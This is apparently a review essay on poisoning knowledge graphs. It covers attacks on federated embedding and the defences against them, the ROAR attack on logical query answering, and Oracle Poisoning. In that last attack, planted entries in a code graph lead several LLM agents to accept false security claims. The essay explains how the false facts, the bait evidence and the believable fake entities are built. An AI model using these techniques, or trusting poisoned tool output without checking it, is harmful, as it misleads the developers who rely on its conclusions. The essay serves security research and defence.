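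Honest participants in federated embedding often have good reasons to learn different vectors for the same entity. A bank and a hospital, for example, record different relations about the same person, and each fits that person's vector to its own relations. *Communication-Efficient Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity-Wise Top-K Sparsification* (2024) criticises FedE for paying too little attention to such differences. *Personalized Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding with Client-Wise Relation Graph* (2024) gives each participant its own weighted mixture of the others' vectors instead of one common average. If similar participants get more weight, this might reduce the influence of an attacker whose vectors look unlike the victim's, but it could also increase the influence of an attacker who imitates the victim.

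The median also needs at least three uploads to protect an entity, because the median of two values is usually defined as their mean. In Chen and colleagues' three-way split of FB15k-237, the average graph size implies that at least a fifth of the entities are missing from one or more graphs. Those entities have at most two uploads, so the median doesn't protect them.

An attacker can gradually defeat median aggregation even if the honest uploads are close together. Suppose few facts constrain an entity's vector, and the honest participants' uploads fall 0.1 on either side of the vector they last received. An attacker who uploads a value 0.1 above that vector moves the median up by 0.1. The honest participants start the next round from the new position, and after ten rounds the vector has moved a whole unit. A filter that compares each round's uploads with one another won't reject the attacker's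 uploads, because they are never outliers.

#### Evidence from other kinds of federated learning

Recent studies of other federated models found that defences can miss attackers and reject honest updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, argue that defences with fixed thresholds or a fixed number of clusters adapt poorly to attackers who change strategy during training, and often discard honest updates when participants have different data. *FedGuard* (2025) describes attackers who craft updates to resemble honest ones, so that a filter accepts them.

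Distance filters performed badly in a test closer to knowledge graphs. In *Rethinking One-Shot Federated Graph Learning* (2026), three malicious participants flipped the labels in their own data to skew a shared model. A filter that selected participants by the distance between their representations gave no robust defence, because each honest participant held only a fragment of the graph and the filter reacted to differences between these fragments instead of isolating the malicious updates. Accuracy stayed high when the server weighted participants by their number of samples and pulled each participant's estimates towards those of its peers.

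FedE could use a similar weighting by giving more influence to participants with more facts about an entity. This would help protect entities that honest participants document well, if the server could trust the counts. But the server doesn't see the facts, so an attacker could claim to have thousands.

Poisoning also tends to work better when a larger share of participants is malicious. *FedGraM* (2025) tested shares of 5%, 10% and 15%, and most existing defences weakened as the share grew. *Hide and Find* (2026) found that older attacks on federated graph learning lost between 25.6% and 53.3% of their success on average when the share fell from 20% to 5%, because averaging smoothed out the malicious signal. Its own attack resisted this smoothing and got past the defences in its tests. In a federation of three, a single attacker makes up 33% of participants, well above all of these shares,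 so smoothing gives small federations little protection.

These results don't show how often robust averaging would stop Zhou and colleagues' attack. Knowledge graph embeddings differ from the models in these tests because each entity has its own vector and its own set of participants. An attacker could therefore be one of ten participants for a common entity but one of two for a rare one. A fair test of a defence would need to report results for common and rare entities separately.

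### Clipping limits each step

A server can also limit an attacker's influence by clipping uploads. It sets a maximum distance between a participant's upload and the last shared vector, and shortens any change that exceeds it. If the shared vector was (1, 0) and the limit is 0.5, the attacker's (3, 0) becomes (1.5, 0), and the average is (1.17, 0) instead of (1.67, 0).

The effect over many rounds depends on how far honest training moves the vector back toward (1, 0) in each round. Suppose the attacker always uploads a vector 0.5 beyond the latest average. If honest training recovers half the distance, the average settles at (1.5, 0), so clipping has contained the attack. If it recovers only a tenth, the average drifts to (3.5, 0), which is further than the (2.67, 0) the attacker would have reached by repeating (3, 0) without clipping.

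A tighter clipping limit slows the drift, but it also slows learning from honest participants, particularly in early rounds, when vectors must move far from their random starting positions. Clipping is therefore most useful when the server can also detect that one participant has been pushing vectors in the same direction over many rounds.

### Privacy defences solve a different problem

Clipping is also used in differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single item in the training data. There it helps keep an attacker from learning whether a participant holds a certain fact, rather than keep a poisoner from changing what that participant predicts.

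Hu and colleagues tested three privacy attacks, one by a server and two by participants. The attackers had to identify which of 1,000 triples were in the victim's training data, and half of them were. The attacks reached F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall) between 0.72 and 0.90. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so the weaker results are only a modest improvement on guessing.

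In one of these attacks, the malicious participant sends false vectors, as a poisoner would. It reverses the vector of the triple's tail entity, so that the triple fits badly, and then watches the next few averages. If the victim holds the triple, the victim's training repairs the fit, and the attacker can infer from the repair that the victim holds it. On TransE and RotatE, F1 scores were mostly around 0.85. The attack works best in the first few rounds of training.

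This repair is the same pull towards honest positions that weakened the poison in the worked case. It suggests that a poisoner would do best to choose false facts that the victim's own triples barely constrain.

#### Noise and its cost

Hu and colleagues designed DP-FLames to stop these leaks. Each participant clips the gradient of every training triple to limit how much one triple can change the vectors, then adds random noise before updating its entity vectors. Standard differentially private training adds noise to every entity's vector, although each small batch of triples involves very few entities. For TransE on FB15k-237, only about 1% of the gradient's entries are active in a batch. DP-FLames adds noise only for the entities it selects as active, and the selection is also differentially private. An adaptive version starts with more noise and reduces it as training progresses.

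Across the attacks, the defence reduced average inference success from 83.1% to 59.4%. The table shows what it cost in MRR.

| Graph and model | No privacy defence | Standard private training | Adaptive DP-FLames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NELL-995, TransE | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| NELL-995, RotatE | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

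Hu and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for TransE on FB15k-237 but not for RotatE on NELL-995, where MRR falls by almost half.

The formal guarantee at this setting is also weak. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one triple changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. The table uses ε = 16, which permits a factor of almost nine million. The main evidence for the defence at this setting is therefore the measured fall in inference success.

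A poisoner can ignore DP-FLames, because each participant clips and adds noise on its own machine and nothing forces an attacker to do either. The defence might still hinder the attacker, since noise in the victim's uploads should make the victim's relations harder to infer. It might also help the attacker, because a false upload is less conspicuous when honest uploads are noisier. Hu and colleagues measured inference and accuracy, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

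#### Sharing relation vectors instead

*Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation* (2022) proposes FedR, in which participants upload their relation vectors and keep their entity vectors private, the reverse of FedE. The reasoning is that anyone with two entities' vectors can work out which relation fits between them, but a relation's vector doesn't reveal which entities it links.

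FedR is a privacy defence, but it would also disrupt Zhou and colleagues' attack. The attacker would no longer receive entity vectors from which to infer relations, and would have no direct way to move a single entity's vector in the victim's model.

They could still upload a false relation vector. In the drug example, changing "treats" from (0, 1) to (1, 1) would move D + treats to (2, 1), where disease Z is. The victim's model would then rank Z above X, the disease D really treats. But the change would also shift the predictions for every other drug, so it would be hard to spoil only one. A victim who monitors ordinary accuracy would be more likely to notice. Further training could also undo some of the damage by moving the entity vectors to fit the new relation vector.

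FedR only helps participants that have relations in common. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, where each relation belongs to a single participant, the server would have nothing to average. The same is true of the banks in their example if they record different kinds of facts about the same customers. To learn from one another, the banks would have to share entity vectors, which an attacker can poison.

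## ROAR: poisoning systems that answer logical queries with embeddings

The embedding models discussed so far complete one triple at a time. But analysts often ask questions that join several facts, such as how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox, a software package for small Linux devices, and also launches denial-of-service attacks. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ROAR, an attack that poisons systems that use embeddings to answer such questions. An earlier version, with different experiments, appears in the preprint *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021).

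### Computing an answer in vector space

Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, developed one of the systems that ROAR attacks. The user writes the question as a structured query, with known entities, called anchors, and unknown ones. In the malware question the anchors are BusyBox and denial of service, and the unknowns are the malware and its mitigation. The system then works forward from the anchors:

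1. It looks up the vector of each anchor.
2. It applies a learned operation for each relation. Multiplying BusyBox's vector by the matrix for "targeted by" gives a vector that stands for malware that targets BusyBox.
3. Where two branches meet, a small neural network combines their vectors into one that stands for malware meeting both conditions. This step is called intersection.
4. It applies the operation for "mitigated by" and returns the entities whose vectors are nearest to the result.

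A database engine given the same query would look for a stored malware entity with both links and return the mitigations linked to it. If a link were missing, it would return nothing. The embedding system returns the entities nearest to the query's embedding, whether or not stored links connect them to the anchors.

This tolerance of missing links is the main reason to use embeddings here, and speed is another. If a system predicts every missing link first and then searches for matches, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns in the query. With Hamilton and colleagues' method, the time to answer a query grows in proportion to its number of links. They also prove that vectors can reproduce a database's answers exactly if their length can grow in proportion to the number of entities. In the ROAR experiments, the vectors have 300 coordinates and the largest graph has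 178,000 entities, so the answers are approximations.

A query can have many correct answers, which a single point represents poorly. *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) therefore represents the query as a box, with a centre and a width in each direction. Applying a relation moves and enlarges the box. Intersecting several boxes gives a smaller box, centred at a weighted average of their centres. Entities inside the final box count as close to the query, and the system ranks the others by their distance from the box.

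### A chosen answer to chosen queries

ROAR's attacker chooses a query pattern and an answer. In one of the medical tests, the pattern starts from a sore throat and asks for the treatment of the underlying condition, and the answer is throat lozenges. The attacker wants every query containing that pattern to return lozenges, whatever other symptoms it mentions, and all other queries to return their usual answers so that nobody notices the attack.

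The attacker can also aim for any wrong answer to the chosen queries. In their 2023 paper, Xi and colleagues call the chosen-answer attack "backdoor" and the any-wrong-answer attack "targeted", whereas in the preprint "targeted" means the chosen-answer attack.

*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a survey, correctly describes ROAR's goal as manipulating the response to a specific query. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues misdescribe this goal when they write that ROAR "degrades link prediction accuracy" and list this among the differences from their own attack on agents that read a graph database. The version of ROAR that seeks any wrong answer does lower accuracy, but only on the chosen queries, and in both versions the attacker tries to preserve accuracy elsewhere. ROAR and their attack therefore have more similar aims than Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest. They differ in where the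 false answer arises, since ROAR has to change the vectors from which the system computes it.

The attacker cannot see those vectors. They have a partial copy of the graph and know the general type of embedding, such as boxes or single vectors. They don't know the queries used to train the system, the queries users will ask or the exact design of the system's neural networks. They train a stand-in system on the partial copy and use it to plan the attack.

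### From the desired vectors to false facts

The attacker first asks where the vectors would have to be for the attack to work. On the stand-in system, they adjust the vectors of the pattern's anchor and its neighbours to minimise

L = average distance(chosen query, chosen answer) + λ · average distance(other query, its true answer)

The first term draws the chosen queries towards the false answer. The second, weighted by λ, penalises damage to other queries. All other vectors stay fixed, on the assumption that a few added facts will have little effect on distant entities.

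As in the 2019 attacks, the attacker then looks for facts that would lead training to produce these vectors. They consider every possible link from an adjusted entity v to another entity v′ and give it a fitness score:

fitness(v, r, v′) = −distance(r applied to v, v′)

Here v has the vector the attacker wants it to have. A fact with high fitness is consistent with that vector, so adding the fact should pull v's real vector toward it. The attacker discards any fact whose relation never links the categories of its two entities in the graph, then adds the 100 remaining facts with the highest scores.

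This search scores facts much as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019, but their score also subtracted how well a fact fits the entity's current position, because a fact that already fits moves the entity little. ROAR omits this term, so some of the 100 facts may contribute very little. The search also ignores how the facts interact. In the chosen-answer tests, adding 200 facts worked less well than adding fewer, which Xi and colleagues attribute to facts interfering with one another.

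One hundred facts are about 0.01% of the 996,000 in the cyber-threat graph. However, they all concern the anchor or entities linked to it, so someone reviewing recent changes to that part of the graph might well notice them. The plausibility test is also weak. It would reject the claim that a vaccine launches a cyberattack but accept any named attack paired with any named malware.

### Misleading the person who writes the query

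ROAR's second method changes the query instead of the graph. Analysts build queries from the evidence they observe, so a malware author can add behaviour to the malware that an analyst will notice and include in the query. Xi and colleagues call this bait evidence. In their example, an analyst asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices. If the malware also shows signs of remote code execution, the analyst adds that as a third condition, which moves the result towards the answer the attacker wants, "reset credentials".

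To find the bait, the attacker first computes the vector that, when intersected with the original query, would bring the result closest to the chosen answer. They then start from that answer and follow links backwards through their copy of the graph, keeping the paths whose vectors are closest to the computed one. They can add at most two paths to each query.

The bait relies on links already in the graph, so checking the stored facts will not reveal it. It works because intersection in vector space behaves like an average, so an extra condition can add an answer that did not meet the original conditions. In an exact query, an extra condition can only remove answers.

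The attacker can combine the two routes by alternating between them. The attacker chooses false facts, updates the stand-in system, chooses bait that works with those facts, and then chooses new facts to suit the bait. In the preprint, the attacker repeats this cycle five times.

### How often the attack worked

The 2023 experiments cover cyber-threat intelligence, medical decision support and general knowledge. The threat graph combines public records of software vulnerabilities, attack techniques and fixes. The medical graph links diseases and treatments to symptoms and genetic evidence. The general-knowledge graphs are Freebase and WordNet benchmarks. The researchers stripped each graph of facts relevant to the test queries, so the systems had to infer the answers.

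The table shows Hits@5 (the share of chosen queries for which the attacker's answer ranked in the top five) and MRR for the combined attack.

| Query | Before attack | Best adapted earlier attack | False facts | Bait | Both | MRR with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
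| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The adapted attacks come from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper and Bhardwaj and colleagues' work on relation patterns. Xi and colleagues gave both attacks the same goal and budget of facts. The adapted attacks move the anchor closer to the chosen answer but do not account for the queries in which the anchor will appear. ROAR samples such queries and optimises for them, which probably explains much of its advantage.

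The paper's introduction reports a success rate of over 0.97 for medical treatments. This is a Hits@5 figure, so a query counts as a success even if four other treatments rank above lozenges. The MRR of 0.71 implies that lozenges ranked first in between 43% and 65% of the queries. Whether lozenges rank first or merely in the top five matters more to a program that acts on the top result than to a doctor who reads the whole list.

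When the attacker wanted any wrong answer, the combined attack reduced Hits@5 for the correct vulnerability from 0.98 to 0.06 and for the correct diagnosis from 0.66 to 0.01. False facts alone reduced them only to 0.72 and 0.44. The evaluation did not include a comparison with random additions, which earlier studies found could account for much of an apparent loss. This matters less for the results where the attacker aimed for a specific answer, because random facts are unlikely to promote one particular answer.

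Treatments were the easiest answers to promote, but the correct treatment was also hard to displace. Its Hits@5 was still 0.45 under the combined attack that aimed for any wrong answer. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to the graph's structure, in which a treatment is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average and a mitigation to 0.64 vulnerabilities.

False facts, with or without bait, did little harm to other queries, lowering their MRR and Hits@5 by at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.12 for the adapted attacks. These figures are averages over queries from across the graph, so they could hide greater damage to queries about the anchor's neighbours, whose vectors the attacker also tries to move.

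#### The preprint's results

The preprint reports even higher success in a threat graph of about 200,000 entities, where the combined attack raised the MRR of a chosen vulnerability from 0 to 0.99. The MRR for mitigations reached only 0.58. Xi and colleagues claim in their introduction that success rates exceed 99% in both cyber-threat hunting and drug repurposing, but the drug results don't support this.

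The drug system answers a different kind of query, predicting the relation between a drug and a disease or between a drug and a gene. The attacker wanted it to predict "biomarker of" for every drug in the nervous-system category. Because the drug graph is much denser, the attacker could add 400 facts and 20 paths per query. With both, the chosen relation ranked first for 46% of drug–disease queries and 44% of drug–gene queries, compared with 10% and 7% with false facts alone.

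The two papers also report different results for bait. In the preprint's cyber-threat tests, bait alone never produced the chosen answer, whereas in the 2023 paper it did better than false facts in every test. A change in how the attacker searches for bait may explain this. The preprint's attacker starts from the entity nearest to the desired vector and looks for bait close to the correct answer. The 2023 paper's attacker starts from the chosen answer, so every path considered already leads there.

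### What made the attack easier or harder

A query with more branches is harder to corrupt, probably because *Query2box* averages the centres of the branches' boxes. If false facts move one anchor and its box by two units, the centre of the combined box moves by one unit when the query has two equally weighted branches, and by 0.4 when it has five. The real weights are learned and need not be equal, but the results follow this pattern. For the preprint's queries whose branches were all one link long, false facts alone gave the chosen answer an MRR of 0.51 with three branches, 0.37 with five and 0.23 with seven.

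Longer branches had the opposite effect. Each learned operation adds some error, so a long branch constrains the answer only loosely, and the attacker's short pattern has more influence on the result. With three branches, the longest of which had three links, the MRR was 0.78.

The attacker also needs a reasonably good copy of the graph. In the main tests, the copy held 70% of the facts in the threat graph and half of the facts in the other graphs. Using half of the general-knowledge graph instead of all of it reduced Hits@5 by less than 0.15. When the overlap fell below about 30%, success dropped sharply, by more than 0.39 on Freebase when the attack used false facts alone. Each copy was the victim's own graph with facts deleted at random. A copy built from public reports would also contain facts that the victim's graph lacks, which might mislead the attacker.

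Xi and colleagues state that ROAR transfers to systems with a different type of embedding, but it is considerably less effective there. When the attacker's stand-in used single vectors and the victim's system used boxes, false facts raised Hits@5 for the chosen vulnerability by 0.14, compared with 0.50 when the types matched. The treatment attack weakened less, with a rise of 0.50 instead of 0.76.

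In all these tests, the researchers inserted false facts and bait directly into the graph and the query, respectively. Real attackers would have to plant reports that the graph's software accepts, or alter malware so that it shows the right symptoms and still runs. ROAR's success rates don't account for the chance that attackers fail to do this.

Xi and colleagues expect ROAR to be ineffective when a system must find the path between two given entities, because the attacker would need to know the path in advance. Other poisoning attacks may not have this limitation. *RAG Safety* (2025) tested false facts on four methods in which a language model answers questions using a knowledge graph, including methods that retrieve paths as evidence. It concludes that all four are highly vulnerable, though the damage varied widely. G-Retriever's F1 score, for example, fell by only 12% on one benchmark.

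### Filtering out suspicious facts

ROAR's two routes need different defences. Xi and colleagues tried to counter false facts with a filter that scores how well each stored fact fits and deletes the worst. The table shows how much the filter worsens results on ordinary queries, measured by Hits@5.

| Share of facts removed | Vulnerability queries | Diagnosis queries | Freebase queries |
|---|---|---|---|
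| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Removing 30% of the facts instead of 10% lowered the false-facts attack's Hits@5 on vulnerability queries by 0.23, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary vulnerability queries by almost as much (0.21). The combined attack was less sensitive to the filter because bait made up for some of the lost facts.

The filter is inefficient because so few of the facts are false. Removing 10% of the threat graph deletes almost 100,000 facts to catch at most 100 false ones. Xi and colleagues don't report how many of the false facts their filter caught.

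A more basic problem is that the filter uses the same measure as the attacker. ROAR picks the false facts with the highest fitness, and the filter deletes the stored facts with the lowest. The attacker calculates fitness from the desired positions in the stand-in system, while the owner uses the positions the real system has learned. But, as with RATA's additions, training on the false facts should raise their fitness in the real system, so the filter may well remove unusual true facts first.

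In the preprint, removing up to 10% of the facts reduced the attack's success only slightly. The removal slightly improved ordinary accuracy on the dense drug graph and slightly reduced it on the sparser threat graph, where each entity has fewer facts.

### Training on queries that contain bait

The second defence trains the system on queries that contain bait, in the form of misleading conditions. For each training query, the owner uses ROAR to generate a version with such conditions, pairs it with the correct answer and adds the pair to the training data. The system should then learn to answer correctly despite the extra evidence.

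In the 2023 tests, this training weakened attacks that sought a chosen answer, particularly when it used more bait per query than the attacker did. It helped much less against attacks that sought any wrong answer. In the preprint, however, it helped most against attacks that sought any wrong answer. The preprint's training used bait designed for that goal, so the defence may work best against the kind of bait used in training.

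The training can also make answers to ordinary queries less accurate. In the preprint, ordinary threat queries started at 0.76 on NDCG@5, which measures how well the top five answers are ranked on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by more than 0.19. The share of drug queries with a correct answer ranked first fell by more than 0.11; for drug–disease queries, that share started at 0.73. An attacker who uses only false facts avoids the defence entirely, because the attack doesn't depend on changing the query.

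Xi and colleagues also combined the defences in the preprint, removing 1% of the facts and training on bait. For vulnerability queries, this lowered the combined attack's score from 0.99 to 0.73, so the attack still usually succeeded. The score for the attack using false facts alone, which had been above 0.5, fell by only 0.05. Accuracy fell by just 0.02 on ordinary threat queries and rose by 0.04 on ordinary drug queries. It would be surprising if deleting 1% of the facts offset most of the accuracy lost by training on bait, so the larger losses from training alone may have come from using more bait than the combined defence did.

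Neither paper properly tests an attacker who adapts to these defences. The experiments vary how much bait each side uses, and the attack recovers some of its effectiveness when the attacker uses more than the owner trained on. They do not include an attacker who knows about the filter and chooses false facts that will survive it, or one who sees the retrained system and designs new bait for it. The measured reductions therefore apply to attackers who ignore the defences, and the preprint leaves robustness against adaptive attacks as an open question.

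## Oracle Poisoning: false facts in a graph that AI agents query directly

ROAR's attacker has to predict how each false fact will affect training. With exact queries, the attacker can skip that step. In the drug example, adding the fact that D treats Y changes the answer to "what does D treat?" from "X" to "X and Y". The attacker still can't be certain that the reader of that answer will believe it.

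Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this on AI agents that query the graph directly. They named the attack Oracle Poisoning because the agents use the graph as an oracle, a source they trust without checking. In the main test, nine language models accepted a false security claim in every valid trial. Under other conditions, some of these models accepted far fewer false claims, sometimes none.

### A code graph and its tool connection

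The team, several of whom work at Microsoft, had permission to test a code knowledge graph that is in everyday use. The graph has about 42 million entities, including functions, classes, software packages and projects. Its links record which functions call each other, which projects depend on which packages, and where programs send their monitoring data. Agents query the graph to answer developers' questions about the code.

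The agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. A question goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the question and the descriptions of the tools it may use.
2. It chooses the graph tool and writes a Cypher query.
3. An MCP server runs the query on the database.
4. The server returns the matching data, which becomes part of the conversation.
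5. The model answers from that data.

The paper calls embedding defences inapplicable because nobody has trained vectors for this graph's entities and relations, and the database finds matches without using vectors. Language models do turn all text into vectors internally, but these are not vectors trained to represent the graph.

The paper writes the agent's conclusion as

C = A(T(G))

where G is the graph, T is the tool connection and A is the agent. The attacker replaces G with an altered graph G′ so that A(T(G′)) differs from A(T(G)), and leaves A and T alone. The definition also requires the agent's reasoning from the altered data to be consistent. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

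Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has no category for corrupting data that a running system reads. The catalogue now has an entry that largely fits, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers placing false or misleading information where an agent's tool will retrieve it, with or without hidden instructions.

### Five preconditions

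According to the paper, a system is potentially vulnerable if it meets five conditions:

1. Agents query a structured data store.
2. An attacker can write to the store, typically because the tools share one set of database credentials.
3. The store keeps no provenance for individual entries.
4. Agents treat query results as true.
5. Nothing compares the entries with the authoritative source, such as the code itself.

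The tested graph met all five conditions, and still did when the team rechecked it after it had grown to about 42.3 million entities. The team also assessed four other code-analysis platforms from public documentation, without attacking them, and judged that only one of the four fully met all five.

Documentation can't settle the fourth condition, because it concerns how models behave. Most of the paper's experiments test that condition.

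Some of these weaknesses also exist in agents that analyse databases. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents, two of them commercial services. It identified eight vulnerabilities, including failure to verify the source of data and reliance on a shared database account, and found each in at least three of the agents. This supports the fourth condition better than the second, because the attackers supplied false content through uploaded data, and the main concern about shared accounts was that users could read restricted tables.

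### Six ways to mislead an agent

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues designed six attacks, each aimed at a different use of the graph.

| Use of the graph | What the attacker adds or changes | Entities created | What the agent wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a package | A fake new version and a fake successor | 3 | Developers should use the attacker's package |
| Tracing dependencies | A harmful library behind a harmless-looking one | 3 | The library is a legitimate part of the project |
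| Reviewing security | A function that supposedly cleans user input | 3 | The program handles input safely |
| Checking monitoring | A false record of where security events go | 4 | The organisation is monitoring the events |
| Writing code | Unsafe code presented as standard practice | 6 | Developers should copy it |
| Checking a known flaw | The security details of a real function | 0 | Developers have fixed the flaw |

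The team ran the first five on the production graph and then deleted all 19 entities. The paper's abstract says all six ran there, but its ethics statement says the team modified no production data, so the sixth apparently ran elsewhere.

The main test used the false claim from the security-review attack. The claim concerned SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them. The team added a chain of three functions to the graph. The first receives a user's request, the second supposedly cleans it and the third passes it to the database. Before the attack, the agent found no record of the first function and replied that it could not confirm that the request was cleaned. Afterwards, it followed the chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

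The team invented the whole chain, so this comparison doesn't involve a real function with a flaw. To hide a real flaw, an attacker would have to attach the false cleaning step to an existing function. That function's genuine links might still show an unprotected route to the database, and the agent might notice the contradiction unless the attacker also deleted those links.

In a follow-up, the agent also had results from the organisation's work records, which contained no mention of the cleaning function. It kept its conclusion, replying that such records don't track every code change. The paper describes its agents as reasoning correctly from false facts, which seems generous in this case. The missing record was only weak evidence against the claim, but a careful reviewer would have been at least a little less confident after seeing it.

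The 19 entities made up 0.000045% of the graph. That fraction is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because an exact query returns only what matches. Three matching entities produce the same result in a graph of a thousand entities as in one of 42 million. The other facts in the graph don't affect that result, unlike the facts around an entity in an embedding model. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say an attack needs at least one or two changes per objective, though their own creation attacks used three to six entities, plus the links between them.

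### Creating an entity and altering a property

Adding a fake entity adds results to a query but doesn't remove the true ones. After the package attack, the genuine package was still in the graph, and the agent preferred the fake because it had a higher version number. Altering a property replaces the true value. If an attacker changes a function's status from "unreviewed" to "reviewed", a query returns only the false status. The function is real and keeps its genuine links, so a check for invented entities wouldn't detect the change.

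To test this variant, the team gave three models a function's altered security details as text and asked whether developers had addressed the flaw. All 89 valid responses accepted the false details. When the team also supplied the earlier, true values, 88 of 89 responses still accepted the false ones, treating the change as a normal update.

Two of the three, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rejected the invented chain of functions when it arrived as text, so the altered property looks more persuasive. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute this to the real function's legitimate origin. But the models saw only the property values, so they couldn't tell that the function was real. A simpler explanation is that the models could read in those values that the function handled database commands safely, whereas they had to infer safety from a cleaning step in the invented chain.

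### Nine models, one question

The main test used a tool that looked like a graph query tool but ignored the query and always returned the same invented chain, with a note that the cleaning step met a recognised security standard. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

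Each model had 30 trials, each in a new session, with instructions to answer yes or no and give a brief justification. In each trial, the model was asked whether the program was protected against SQL injection and told to check the graph. The paper stresses that the models chose to call the tool themselves, but the question had already directed them to it.

Two members of the team independently classified each response, and a third settled disagreements. One of the 270 trials timed out. In the other 269, the agent accepted the false claim, and the raters classed no response as sceptical.

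The figure of 269 overstates the variety in the test, because each model answered the same question from the same data 30 times, with some randomness in how it responded. The 95% confidence interval for each model, roughly 88% to 100%, covers chance variation between those repeats but not a different question or a different false fact. A second test partly fills this gap. All nine models accepted the fake package in all 270 trials, so the result doesn't depend on one claim about SQL injection.

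### When the models accepted less

The paper reports several conditions under which acceptance fell.

| Condition | Models | Trials per model | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Nine | 30 | 100% |
| Main test, strict scoring | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 80% |
| Open-ended request | Three | 30 | 3.3%, 6.9% and 55.2% |
| Obviously suspicious names | Three | 20 | 0% |
| Reasonable names with a visible inconsistency | Three | 20 | 15% to 32% |
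| Visibly unsafe code | Three | 10 | 0% to 20% |
| Same claim given as plain text | GPT-5.1 | 30 | 0% |

Strict scoring changes the result only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the other eight models scored 100% under both methods. The raters first classed six of Sonnet's 30 responses as mixed because those responses accepted the claim but added caveats. The team later counted them as acceptances because they still answered yes. That is reasonable if a program acts on the yes, but a person who reads the caveats might investigate further.

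#### Asking for an analysis

When the team asked the models to analyze the function's security instead of answering yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that the models behind these lower figures hedged instead of committing to a verdict, so the figures don't mean that the models detected the poison. Their scoring rubric puts answers that hedge without questioning the data in a separate "mixed" category, so a model could repeat the false chain in its analysis without being counted as accepting it. A developer who read that analysis could still believe that the cleaning function existed.

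The paper justifies its use of direct questions by saying that agents receive them most often, but it offers no usage data. An automated check before a software release might well need a yes or no answer, while a developer exploring unfamiliar code would probably ask something broader.

#### Making the false fact believable

The team also varied the attacker's skill. Every model rejected entities with obviously suspicious names. When the names were reasonable but some other detail looked wrong, such as the file type, acceptance was 31.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% for GPT-5-mini and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reached 100% when the names followed the graph's conventions and the data mentioned a recognised standard. (The paper says it used strict scoring for this comparison, but that should give Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% at this level, as in the main test.)

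The attack therefore takes only modest skill. Anyone who can read the graph can look up its naming conventions, as the paper's attacker does first. The 0% result for crude fabrications does show that the models weren't answering yes to everything.

The models were less likely to accept unsafe code because they had learned in training that the planted patterns were bad practice. Their training didn't cover which functions exist in a private codebase, so it gave them no basis for rejecting the invented cleaning function. False facts about private matters are therefore probably easier to plant than false claims about general ones.

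#### Text or tool

GPT-5.1 rejected the claim in all 30 trials when it arrived as text in the user's message and accepted it in all 30 when it came from a tool. Acceptance by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rose from 0% to 100%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's reversal solely to how the data arrived, and warn that tests using plain text can make a model look safer than it is.

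The warning is sound, but the explanation is less certain because the published prompts for the two conditions differ in wording, and the tool returned structured data while the text version described the chain in a sentence. A separate experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied four features of the prompt in all 16 combinations, with ten trials each. The model always accepted the claim when it came in the user's message. When the claim came from a tool, the model accepted it 100% of the time as structured data, but between 40% and 100% of the time as plain text. Tool delivery therefore didn't make this model more likely to accept the claim, and in some combinations made it less likely.

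GPT-5.1's answers also depended on the names used. In another text-only test, it accepted the claim in all 20 trials when the invented names carried a prefix marking them as a security test, and in none when the team removed the prefix. One would expect such a label to make a model more suspicious. A result that changes this easily is a poor basis for calling GPT-5.1 either resistant or vulnerable when it reads plain text.

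### Limits of the design

The fixed tool response removes one way the attack can fail. In normal use, the planted facts matter only if the agent writes a query that finds them, and models often write wrong queries. *CypherGuard* (2026), a study of automatic query correction, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the right result on 71.76% of the CypherBench test questions without correction. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 63.42% right.

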